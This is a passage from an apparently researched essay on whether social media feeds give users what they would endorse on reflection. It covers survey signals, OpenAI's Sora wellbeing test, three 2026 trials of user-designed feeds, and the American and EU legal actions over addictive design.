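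A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. Someone who rejects one video about a medical mishap may not object to all of them, and research assistants and a machine-learning model, rather than the volunteers, decided which videos counted as similar. Still, a "Not interested" button that stops only one unwanted recommendation in nine is weak on most interpretations. If refusing a video has so little effect, a company can't fairly infer that people want the videos they keep getting.

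### How platforms use the answers

Platforms run far larger surveys than outside researchers can, partly because they know engagement can mislead them. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of these surveys. It summarises a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms and the public evidence for what they reported. Five of the seven platforms surveyed users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was "worth your time". They survey only a small random sample of users, predict how everyone else would answer, and add that prediction to the ranking score, as in the earlier worked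 example. A small share of users produces most of the engagement, so a random sample represents users more evenly than clicks do. But people can ignore a survey, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

One platform said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual survey answers. That is too weak to tell whether a particular user will value a particular post, but it can still improve a feed on average. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, posts in the top tenth of predictions would receive answers averaging about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 64 per cent of all answers. The models also worked better for some subjects and users than for others.

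The wording of the question matters too. People rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate good posts from excellent ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is "good for the world".

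Companies sometimes word a survey question to get the results they want. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can search for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial decision to show some posts less. Users who answered a question about one post didn't approve that decision, even if it is a good one.

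### Short tests and long-term use

Companies typically test a feed change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which such a test would have misled the company. In the 2019 experiment that removed many of Facebook's quality terms, activity was higher by most measures after a month, with views up about 0.4 per cent, but after two years activity was lower. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group.

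Ravi Iyer, the former Meta employee, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept a loss on their current metrics for a benefit that takes two years to appear. A manager may have changed jobs by then.

Both cases involved quality scores, which rate a post the same way for every viewer, so they don't show that surveys have the same effect. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Evidence that surveys improve retention would give companies a reason to use them, but it wouldn't show that users approve of the result. The students who kept using TikTok, for example, would have paid for everyone to leave it.

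### "Meaningful social interactions"

In a survey published in 2024, Steve Rathje and colleagues asked 511 Americans what goes viral on social media and what should. People generally thought that divisive posts and misinformation were likely to spread but shouldn't, and that accurate and educational posts should spread but were less likely to. These are opinions about what is good for everyone, and someone who holds them could still want some outrage in their own feed.

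Meta has run a continuing survey that asks people about experiences such as bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. Outside the companies, the Neely Center at the University of Southern California, where Iyer is managing director, also surveys users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, outside surveys have reproduced many of the platforms' internal results, including people's reports of bad experiences with political content. Such surveys can reveal harm that software misses, because whether a message feels like harassment depends partly on who sent it.

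Changes to ranking often affect what people report seeing, but rarely have a detectable effect on their satisfaction with the platform. They typically change broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The later Prosocial Ranking Challenge also found only small effects.

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", its best-known attempt to rank by something more valuable than engagement. A platform can't observe whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook relied mainly on comments, reshares and reactions, and gave more weight to exchanges between people who were close. These were still forms of engagement. A system that counts comments will reward a comment under a friend's post whether it is a congratulation or another insult in a long argument.

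Facebook compared users who had the new ranking, which was meant to make interactions more meaningful, with a group who had kept the old one. The new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent. Larger tests found little or no change in whether people were satisfied with the feed, thought it relevant or saw the people who mattered to them in it. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months.

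Ranking also changes what people publish. Iyer told Hendrix that many publishers complained to Meta that its incentives led them to produce things they weren't proud of. By 2021 Facebook had stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also modified their ranking for political and health posts.

### OpenAI's test for Sora

OpenAI set itself a more demanding test when it launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, in autumn 2025. Altman wrote in *Sora 2* that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without the app. Otherwise, he wrote, OpenAI would make significant changes, and it would close the service if those failed. This test comes closer to reflective endorsement than "worth your time" does, because users have to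 consider their whole lives over six months and compare using the app with not using it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since given an example of why the period matters. The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) reports that while OpenAI was developing Sora, he made himself use TikTok to learn about it. He began with ten minutes before bed, and one Saturday afternoon he spent three hours on it. He said he was "really enjoying it in the moment like a drug", and a survey shown between videos might have recorded him as a satisfied user, but he then deleted the app.

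The result of OpenAI's test would depend on who counts as a user. Suppose half the people who try an app stop using it. If 60 per cent of those who stay say it improved their lives, but only 20 per cent of those who leave do, the app passes if the company surveys only current users but fails if it surveys everyone, because the overall figure is 40 per cent. An app could also pass while leaving nearly half its users worse off.

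Six months of use might also change how users judge the app. In the earlier example of Digest and Arena, the user came to approve of the quarrelsome feed because it had given them a taste for quarrels. Altman promised that if users truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", Sora would help them do it. Some of them might have been content after six months of this, even though the prospect would have dismayed them at the start. OpenAI could have checked for this by also asking new users what they hoped the app would do for them, and comparing their answers with their later verdicts.

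OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any results from the test. Altman's launch post mentioned periodic checks on users' mood and well-being, but the examples of ranking signals in OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) don't include survey answers. They include views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less of something, and users' ChatGPT history.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, only about six months after the first users got the app. It went offline on 26 April. A spokesperson told Engadget that the company was narrowing its focus as demand for computing power grew. Altman also described the decision as one about resources, according to Business Today's *I felt terrible…,” said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026). Çelebi (2026), in *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, reports that Altman also didn't want to add the addictive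 features that would have made the app commercially viable. Both explanations could be true, since an app that costs too much to run can either close or try to hold people's attention for longer. But neither concerns what users thought of their time with the app, so the closure isn't evidence that Sora failed its test.

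## Trials of feeds built from users' considered preferences

Researchers can help people work out what they want from a feed, build one to match, and see whether they still prefer it once they are using it. This is stronger evidence of endorsement than ratings or regretted sessions alone, which are judgements of a feed somebody else designed, because people find out what it is like to get what they asked for. Someone who asks for more science and less celebrity gossip may like the result or may find after two evenings that she misses the gossip. If what people say and what they do agree, defenders of revealed preference also have less reason to object.

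Kim and colleagues concluded that ranking by stated preferences could usefully complement engagement-based ranking, but their participants did not have to use the feeds they designed. In three trials published in 2026, people saw real posts selected or ranked according to their own wishes.

### Nineteen sliders

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people re-rank their own X feeds using Schwartz's 19 basic values, the list that Epstein and colleagues used to audit X. The language model GPT-4o scored every post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it supported each value. Users set a slider for each value from −1 (show me less) to +1 (show me more). The system multiplied each score by the slider setting for that value, added up the results for each post and sorted the posts by their totals. Engagement-based ranking also uses a weighted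 sum, but the company sets the weights.

Suppose a user weights caring at +1, achievement at +0.5 and power at −1. A post about a food-bank collection, rated 5 for caring and 0 for the other two, scores 5. A colleague's news about her first published article, rated 1 for caring and 5 for achievement, scores 3.5. An executive's boast about sacking a department, rated 4 for achievement and 6 for power, scores −4 and ranks last.

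The first experiment tested whether people could see the effect of ranking by a single value. The 141 participants answered a 57-question survey about their values, and the researchers re-ranked about 270 posts from each person's "For You" feed by one of that person's leading values. Participants then saw the top 20 re-ranked posts beside the top 20 in X's own order, without labels, and said which feed contained more of the value. They were correct in 76.1 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were correct 89.7 per cent of the time when the value was caring, but did no better than chance when it was "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting other people.

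In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Some could move only one, some up to five, and some all 19. They then tried to pick out their own feed in four new sets of posts. People who had moved one slider succeeded in 72.6 per cent of trials, and people who had moved more than one in 61.5 per cent. If people guessed when they couldn't tell the feeds apart, the second figure means that those who had moved more than one slider recognised their own feed a little less than a quarter of the time.

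The researchers also compared the order of posts in the two feeds for the 47 people who could move every slider. The rank correlation averaged only 0.06, so the feeds would agree on which of any two posts came first about 53 per cent of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see, and X's order does seem to depend little on them. But the figure doesn't show that X's ranking works against what people want, because a feed sorted by post length would probably also be uncorrelated with X's order. The sliders also only rearranged the 200 or so posts that X's algorithm had already chosen.

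People's slider settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with the values they held, so a survey of someone's values is only a rough guide to the feed they would ask for. The experiments measured whether people could recognise a feed, and someone can recognise their feed without liking it. The researchers say only a longer study could show whether people would choose value-based feeds over engagement-based ones.

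### A feed built from an interview

Sliders limit people to a fixed list of values, but people who can ask for anything often describe what they want too vaguely. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI interviewer could help.

Each of the 400 participants first chose a kind of feed, such as sport or local news, and described it in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to an interview with a language model, which covered the feed's purpose, then its topics, and finally the tone and other qualities they wanted in its posts. After each answer, these participants said how important it was that the feed follow that preference. The other half wrote a second description after reading instructions that listed similar points to consider.

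A language model used each description to filter and rank between 10,000 and 20,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Participants saw the top 20 posts from each of their two feeds side by side in random order, rated all 40 posts and said which feed they preferred.

| How people made the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
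|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Writing with instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Among participants with a preference, 62 per cent of the interviewed group and 54 per cent of the writing group chose the new feed. The writing group's result was close enough to an even split that it could be due to chance. Interviewed participants disliked 22 per cent of the posts in their new feed, compared with 28 per cent in their first.

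The interview helped most when people had left out something important. One participant wanted news about "my community", and the interviewer asked which city or region that meant. The participant said north-east Ohio and found the new feed more local, with fewer irrelevant weather alerts. But some people's answers made their feeds too narrow. Several called their feeds repetitive, and one Star Wars fan got posts that had nothing to do with Star Wars, probably because too few posts met all the conditions.

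Both feeds came from the participant's own words, so the trial shows that an interview captures people's wishes better than a short description does. It doesn't show that they would prefer either feed to the one X or Instagram gives them. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it. The writing group also put in extra work and showed no clear preference for the resulting feed, which is some evidence against this explanation, although writing took less time than the interview.

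### Prompts during browsing

A single interview can't capture later changes in people's interests, and people may forget what they asked for. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) therefore tried to build reflection into browsing in *Compass*. They define reflective preferences as ones that also take account of how people want a feed to shape their time and attention.

Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. Users write short preferences, such as "scientific fun facts", and label each one "See More" or "Avoid". If it is unclear whether a video matches a preference, the extension prompts the user for an answer. It may suggest a new preference when someone dislikes a video, and it occasionally summarises what they have been watching.

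The extension removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference. If fewer than 6 per cent of the videos in a 48-hour period match a "See More" preference, it searches for suitable videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more of the same. If this has too little effect, it inserts a suitable video directly into the feed.

Fifteen people took part in the trial, which ran for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight used Compass. The other seven used a version without prompts and had to open a separate page to revise their preferences or adjust the feed again.

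People in both groups wrote about ten preferences each. With Compass, 49.3 per cent of the videos people watched matched at least one "See More" preference, compared with 20.3 per cent in the other group. Compass users revised their preferences 92 times, an average of 11.5 times each, while the comparison group made one revision in total.

The difference in matching videos mostly shows that the software did what its designers intended. It inserted 107 videos itself and ran its background searches more than three times as often as the simpler version. Software also judged which videos matched, and when the researchers compared a similar set of its judgements with participants' own, they found a fair number of mistakes. The comparison feeds were improving by about six percentage points a session, so a longer trial might have found a smaller gap.

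The figures for viewing time are more informative about what people wanted. Matching videos made up 49.3 per cent of the videos Compass users watched but 58.7 per cent of their viewing time, which suggests they stayed longer with the videos they had asked for. In the comparison group, the two figures were almost equal, at 20.3 and 21.0 per cent. The matching videos may just have been longer, but viewing time is better evidence of a preference when it agrees with what the person has said.

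Users' reflection was fairly light. In 76 of the 92 revisions, they marked a video as a good or bad example of an existing preference, and they edited the text in only ten. Most preferences concerned topics, such as Formula 1 or stand-up comedy, rather than variety, pace or compulsive viewing. A user could get exactly the videos she asked for and still watch for longer than she wanted. Because the researchers set the length of the sessions, the trial can't show whether Compass would help her stop.

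Compass users felt more in control of their feeds, but they weren't reliably more likely to say they had scrolled with a purpose or spent their time well. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they averaged 3.6 out of 5, and the comparison group averaged 3.1. Chance could easily explain that difference in so small a trial.

### What each trial compared

| Trial | How people reflected | Comparison | Did people know which feed was which? | Length |
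|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | Chose how much weight to give each value | X's order for the same pool of posts | No, their task was to work it out | One session |
| Popowski and colleagues | Answered questions about purpose, topics and qualities | A feed based on their own first description | The feeds had no labels, but people may have guessed | One session of about 40 minutes |
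| Barua and colleagues | Responded to prompts while watching | The same software without prompts | Each person used one version and learned its features beforehand | Up to five half-hour sessions in ten days |

None of these trials had people spend time with both their ordinary feed and one built from their considered preferences, and then choose between them. The slider experiments used the platform's own ranking as the comparison but didn't measure which feed people preferred. The interview trial recorded participants' preferences, but only about feeds they had described themselves. Only the Compass trial lasted longer than a single session, and it had no comparison group using ordinary YouTube Shorts.

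Two of the systems also depended on engagement-based ranking. The sliders reordered posts that X had already selected, and Compass steered YouTube's algorithm because Barua and colleagues wanted to keep the benefits of personalisation. Even if people clearly preferred these feeds, they might be endorsing engagement-based ranking with some corrections.

The participants were paid volunteers, and those in the slider and interview studies all lived in the United States and came from online survey panels. This matters less for comparisons between randomly assigned groups than for estimating how many people would want such a feed. The Compass trial has a more serious problem. Its researchers recruited people through personal connections and assigned them alternately to the two groups. Five of the seven people in the comparison group normally used short-video apps for at least two hours a day,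 but none of the eight Compass users did. Heavier users may revise their preferences less, or feel less in control, whatever software they use. Barua and colleagues treat their results as suggestive, which seems right.

### Do the questions create the preferences?

An interviewer who asks whether a comedy feed should include political satire may prompt an opinion the person didn't already hold. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that people often construct their preferences during the interview instead of retrieving them from memory, and that participants often adopted the model's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them.

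The interview also seems to have raised people's standards. Everyone's first feed was built from a short description they gave before the researchers assigned them to a group, yet people who were then interviewed rated the posts in that feed lower than people in the writing group did. The researchers estimated, using a statistical model, that the interviewed group liked its new feed about as much as the writing group liked its first. A company that looked only at average ratings might therefore conclude that interviews achieved nothing, even though interviewed people tended to prefer their new feed to their first.

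A new preference can still be the person's own. Reflection is supposed to change people's minds, and someone who becomes harder to please after considering what they want may be judging better. Christman's test is whether they would object to how the preference developed. People can see an interviewer's questions and decline its suggestions, which they can't easily do with a ranking model that adjusts to each pause.

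The objection is more serious if people's answers depend on which examples the interviewer happens to offer. Researchers could test this by interviewing people twice, some weeks apart and with different examples, and checking whether the two resulting feeds are similar. Who writes the questions also matters, because a platform might suggest the topics that keep people watching longest. Users would then approve of a feed that the platform had helped them design to suit its own commercial interests.

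### One-sided feeds

People who design their own feeds may leave out whatever challenges them. When Milli and colleagues simulated a timeline based on stated preferences, it reduced hostility mainly by removing the other side's tweets.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that a platform could limit how far one user can turn a value up or down compared with everyone else, or add widely appealing posts that express opposing values. Popowski and colleagues worry that people given complete control will choose "candy" over "vegetables". They want people to keep separate feeds for purposes such as news, friends and entertainment, and suggest that the software could recommend informative feeds.

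The trials give a little reassurance. People who could use all 19 sliders increased posts about concern for others, including tolerance, about three and a half times as much as posts about achievement, power and wealth. Compass didn't detectably reduce the variety of videos, although with 15 participants only a large reduction was likely to show up. Neither result is much evidence about political news, where a one-sided feed would matter most.

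Limits on users' choices need a justification separate from reflective endorsement. Someone may decide after careful thought to avoid the news altogether because it makes her miserable and she can do nothing about the events it reports. A platform that showed her news anyway might help democracy, but it would override the considered judgement that a feed based on reflective endorsement is supposed to follow.

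### Will people use the controls?

Few people use platforms' existing controls, and the Compass trial suggests that even willing volunteers forget about such controls. The comparison group were paid and had an hour-long introduction, yet they asked the software to readjust their feeds fewer than two times each on average. One participant forgot the software existed and described it as "out of sight, out of mind".

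Designers have good reason not to rely on a settings page. Prompts helped a great deal in the Compass trial, where users made 73 of their 92 revisions without leaving the feed. People can also adopt feeds that others have made. Barua and colleagues say that only a small fraction of users build their own feed on platforms that allow it, but Popowski and colleagues point out that Bluesky offers tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users.

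On a much larger scale, Meta has begun to let people describe what they want to see. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced "Your Algorithm" for Reels that December. Users see an AI-generated summary of their inferred interests and can type in topics they want more or less of. Instagram extended the feature to its Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, where labels such as "From Running" show which interest led to a recommendation. Facebook added a version for its feed and Reels in October, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*. *User Control*, a list of Meta's settings last updated in March 2026, also includes custom feeds and a similar feature called "Dear Algo" on Threads, Meta's text-based network.

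The summary gives people something to react to, as the interviewer's suggestions did. But users mostly respond with a list of topics, and Instagram's description of the feature doesn't mention asking what they want the feed for or how long they want to spend on it. According to the headline of Bell (2026), *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, people also can't use the feature to get more posts from accounts they follow. The American diary study of regret found that people regretted sessions spent on such posts less than sessions on recommended ones. Instagram has a separate chronological feed of followed accounts, but someone who wants a mixture has to switch between the two feeds.

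Other designs would make it easier for users to change their minds. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that platforms keep a log of each user's typed instructions, with buttons beside each one to strengthen or weaken it. Users could then review past instructions and decide whether they still agree with them. Mangalam (2026) reports in *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations* that Instagram has tested shortcuts for adjusting recommendations while browsing. The Compass trial suggests that people would use such shortcuts more than a separate page.

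Social Media Today, a trade publication, predicted that most people wouldn't use "Your Algorithm", but offered no data. Instagram's announcements give no figures on how many people use the feature, how many keep using it or whether they like their feeds better afterwards. Meta could answer these questions with the randomised tests it already runs on other changes.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that engagement can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). His claim about satisfaction, if true, is a reason to doubt that most people would be happier seeing the newest posts first. But people who dislike a chronological feed might still prefer a feed built from their own description to the one Instagram chooses for them.

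## Company records, court cases and regulators' findings

Outsiders can't easily check a claim such as Mosseri's, that satisfaction drops sharply on a chronological feed. Only the platforms can change the feeds of millions of people at once, track those users for years and compare their behaviour with what they say in surveys. Companies publish little of this research, but some of it becomes public when an employee leaks it, a lawsuit forces its disclosure or a regulator demands a risk assessment. Courts and regulators also judge the feeds themselves, using legal tests that don't depend on whether users would endorse the feed on reflection.

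### What the companies' own tests found

Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok in October 2024, and faulty redactions in the complaint let public-radio journalists read passages about the company's internal research. One passage describes a tool that interrupts teenagers after an hour on the app but lets them continue. In TikTok's tests, average use fell by 1.4 per cent, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Adults in the *Digital Addiction* experiment cut their use by 16 per cent with limits they set themselves. The two groups differ too much for a close comparison, but a prompt that people can quickly dismiss seems to do very little. TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context.

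Another internal study became public in November 2025, in a filing by American school districts that are suing Meta. According to the filing, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts say Meta then dropped the project, saying bad publicity had influenced the answers. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. The objection has some merit, since people who expect to feel better without Facebook may report that they do. But the much larger deactivation experiment before the 2020 election found an effect in the same direction. That experiment is the better guide to the size of the effect because its researchers published their methods.

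Companies also have to disclose some of their reasoning under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's risk assessment for 2025. In the assessment, TikTok accepts that a long run of similar videos can harm people's well-being even if each video follows the platform's rules. It groups this risk with overuse and social comparison, and rates the category as medium-high risk before its safeguards and medium risk after them.

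The main safeguard is "dispersion", software meant to break up runs of similar videos. TikTok supports the lower rating by citing its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But Isola points out that the number of removals isn't evidence of whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that break no rule. TikTok also counted how many users had adopted the tools it offers them, but didn't measure whether the tools helped.

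TikTok may have had better evidence. According to an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, the company kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. One death can't show what the changes would have prevented, but comparing the control group with other users might, and would be much better evidence about dispersion than a count of removed videos.

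These records are not a fair sample of what the companies know. Lawyers pick the most damaging passages from huge numbers of documents, and companies publish what makes them look good. Regulators also withhold information. In March, Verfassungsblog (2026) noted that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had announced findings against TikTok in February without yet publishing the full text. It helps to separate tests from opinions, since an employee's email comparing an app to a drug shows only what one person thought. It also helps to look for independent research on the same question, which exists for Project Mercury.

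### The American cases

| Proceeding | Status | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles trial of Meta and YouTube | Jury verdict in March 2026; Meta has appealed | Did the design of these products harm this user? |
| New Mexico's case against Meta | Jury verdict in March 2026 | Did Meta enable child exploitation on its platforms? |
| The states' case against Meta | Settled in August 2026 without a verdict | Did Meta encourage compulsive use, misuse children's data and mislead the public? |
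| Challenge to California's SB 976 | Preliminary ruling for the state in August 2026 | May the state require a parent's consent to a personalised feed? |
| European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta | Preliminary findings in February, July and November 2026 | Did the company properly assess and reduce the risks of its design? |

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed a young user, and awarded $6 million in damages. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Mike Masnick describes both verdicts in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

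The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether a product had injured one person, which is a different question from whether users would endorse it on reflection. An app might worsen a woman's sleep and anxiety, and she might still decide, knowing this, that the friends she made there were worth it. Millions of other people might wish they scrolled less without having suffered anything a court would call an injury. The New Mexico verdict has less to do with engagement-based ranking because it concerned the exploitation of children on Meta's platforms.

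The largest case, the states' suit against Meta, went to trial in federal court in northern California on 18 August. Eight days later, 51 attorneys general announced a settlement worth up to $17 billion over ten years. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the states had accused Meta of driving compulsive use by children, collecting data from those under 13 and lying about the safety of its platforms. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the judge entered the agreement as a judgment on the day the parties filed it. Meta denies the allegations, and no jury decided whether they were true. According to the Expert Institute, Florida did not join the settlement and intends to go to trial. Individuals and school districts are still suing.

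Under the settlement, users under 18 are limited by default to two hours a day and can't use the apps between midnight and six in the morning. Only a parent can lift either restriction. The daily limit falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. Teenagers can also choose a feed without personalisation. Rubinowitz, a critic quoted by Techopedia, objects that the states limited use of the apps but left infinite scroll and the personalised feed in place.

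Letting young people opt out of personalised ranking is a small step towards testing whether they endorse it. But staying on the default feed wouldn't show approval, and the value of the option depends on what the alternative is like. Larry Magid, an online-safety campaigner who advises Meta, told Sataua (2026), in *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*, that he had switched his own Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back. His choice is better evidence of endorsement than leaving the setting alone for years, because he had tried both feeds and could say why he preferred one. He added that teenagers describe much darker feeds than his, full of misogyny and racism.

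The settlement may also improve the evidence. Meta must accept an independent auditor, and CyberInsider reports that Meta will give a new research foundation data from users who agree to share it. Users who agree may differ from those who don't, but outside researchers would have a source of data other than leaks.

### The European Commission's findings

The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create (Article 34) and to reduce them effectively (Article 35). In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had failed to do either. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations as addictive features, and criticises TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the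 app at night. The Commission also thought TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the test described in the Kentucky complaint. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook, again citing infinite scroll and autoplay (Hutchinson, *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*, 2026). Meta must change key features or risk a fine that could reach billions of euros, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026).

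In both of those findings, ranking was one feature among several. On 6 November the Commission targeted the ranking itself, in a third set of preliminary findings against TikTok that year. Officials told journalists that, as far as they knew, no regulator had done this before. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, concentrating on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They concluded that long runs of these videos could harm people even if each seemed harmless, that dispersion didn't work, and that tapping "not interested" stopped having an effect after a while. Martin reports that the investigators kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge the tests. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to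 Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok can still challenge the evidence. If the Commission confirms a breach, it could fine the company up to 6 per cent of its annual turnover.

A risk assessment is about harm and whether the company took it seriously. A company could pass by carefully measuring the risks and reducing them, even if most of its users wished they had never installed the app. It could also fail because its feed badly hurt a minority, even if most users would endorse the feed.

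The Commission has proposed that TikTok recommend videos based on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This would come closer to recommending what users endorse, but how much they reflected on their answers would depend on how TikTok asked. A teenager preoccupied with her weight might well type "diet tips" if TikTok gave her a box to fill in.

The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely *solely* on engagement when recommending content to children. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve it. Read literally, the rule would change little, because platforms already use other signals, and a signal with a small weight can leave the order of posts unchanged. To have much effect, the rule would have to set how much weight platforms must give the other signals.

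### Whether a personalised feed is a mirror

California's SB 976 restricts "addictive feeds", meaning personalised feeds built from a user's past behaviour. Platforms must get verifiable consent from a parent before showing a minor such a feed, and must by default limit minors to an hour of it a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what to show people is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. On 5 August 2026 the federal judge Edward Davila refused to block these provisions while the case continues, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win.

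Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, quotes Judge Davila's reasoning. In 2024 the Supreme Court had treated content moderation as protected expression, and Davila agreed that a decision to ban self-harm videos expresses a value. But he thought a platform shows someone cat videos only because a model predicts that the person will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. He called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

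Davila's word "perceived" refers to what the software infers, not to what people want. He was also addressing only whether the feed carries a message from the company. As a description of how ranking works, the mirror is misleading. A platform can reorder a person's feed by changing its weights, as X has done, while their interests stay the same. Audits of Twitter and X found that the ranking partly conflicted with what users said they wanted and valued. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched on X's algorithm changed some of their opinions and began following different accounts, so the feed can also change the people it is supposed to reflect.

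The TikTok case shows how inferring interest from viewing can go wrong, since people also look at things that frighten them. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's finding that when someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss or body image, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest".

Judge Davila's description of the feed as a mirror is partly right. Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked timeline overall, which would be unlikely if it ignored their interests. But correcting his description could help the companies. If they set the weights according to which reactions they think are worth having, and mark down clickbait and low-quality news, their ranking starts to look more like the editorial judgement that Davila said it lacked. To make that argument, the companies would have to say that the feed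 expresses their own choices, which would make it harder to tell the public that it simply gives people what they want. They could also win this point and still lose the case, since American courts sometimes uphold laws that restrict speech if the state has a strong enough reason.

### Whether the verdicts outrun the science

Critics of the verdicts make a legal argument and a scientific one. The legal one concerns Section 230, an American law under which websites generally aren't liable for what their users post. The trial judge in Los Angeles let the case go ahead because it concerned "product design and other non-speech issues". Masnick imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would get hooked, and concludes that the content does the harm and that the courts have found a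 way around Section 230. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom he quotes, calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory". Masnick fears that the same theory will be used against small forums, which also have to put posts in some order.

Design can still make a difference even if, as the paint example shows, it needs content to do harm. In the crisp-bowl model, breaks between items shorten a session without changing the value of any item, so design can affect how long people spend on the same posts. Courts can judge an endless scroll or a notification at two in the morning without considering what the posts were about. They can't judge ranking that way, because a complaint that a feed showed a girl too many diet videos is partly a complaint about the videos. The objection is therefore stronger against lawsuits over ranking than against those over the other features.

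Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not for the vast majority of users. The experiments on time use support her view of typical users. Hardly any research separates the effects of the ranking from those of the rest of the app, so a jury that blames "design" goes beyond what the published experiments have shown.

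But a jury hears about one plaintiff, not the average user, and a tiny average effect is compatible with severe harm to a few people. Nesi herself argues that reserving the word "addiction" for those few strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable. Citing the verdicts as proof that feeds are addictive in general is harder to defend, because a trial about one user can't establish that.

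### Children and teenagers

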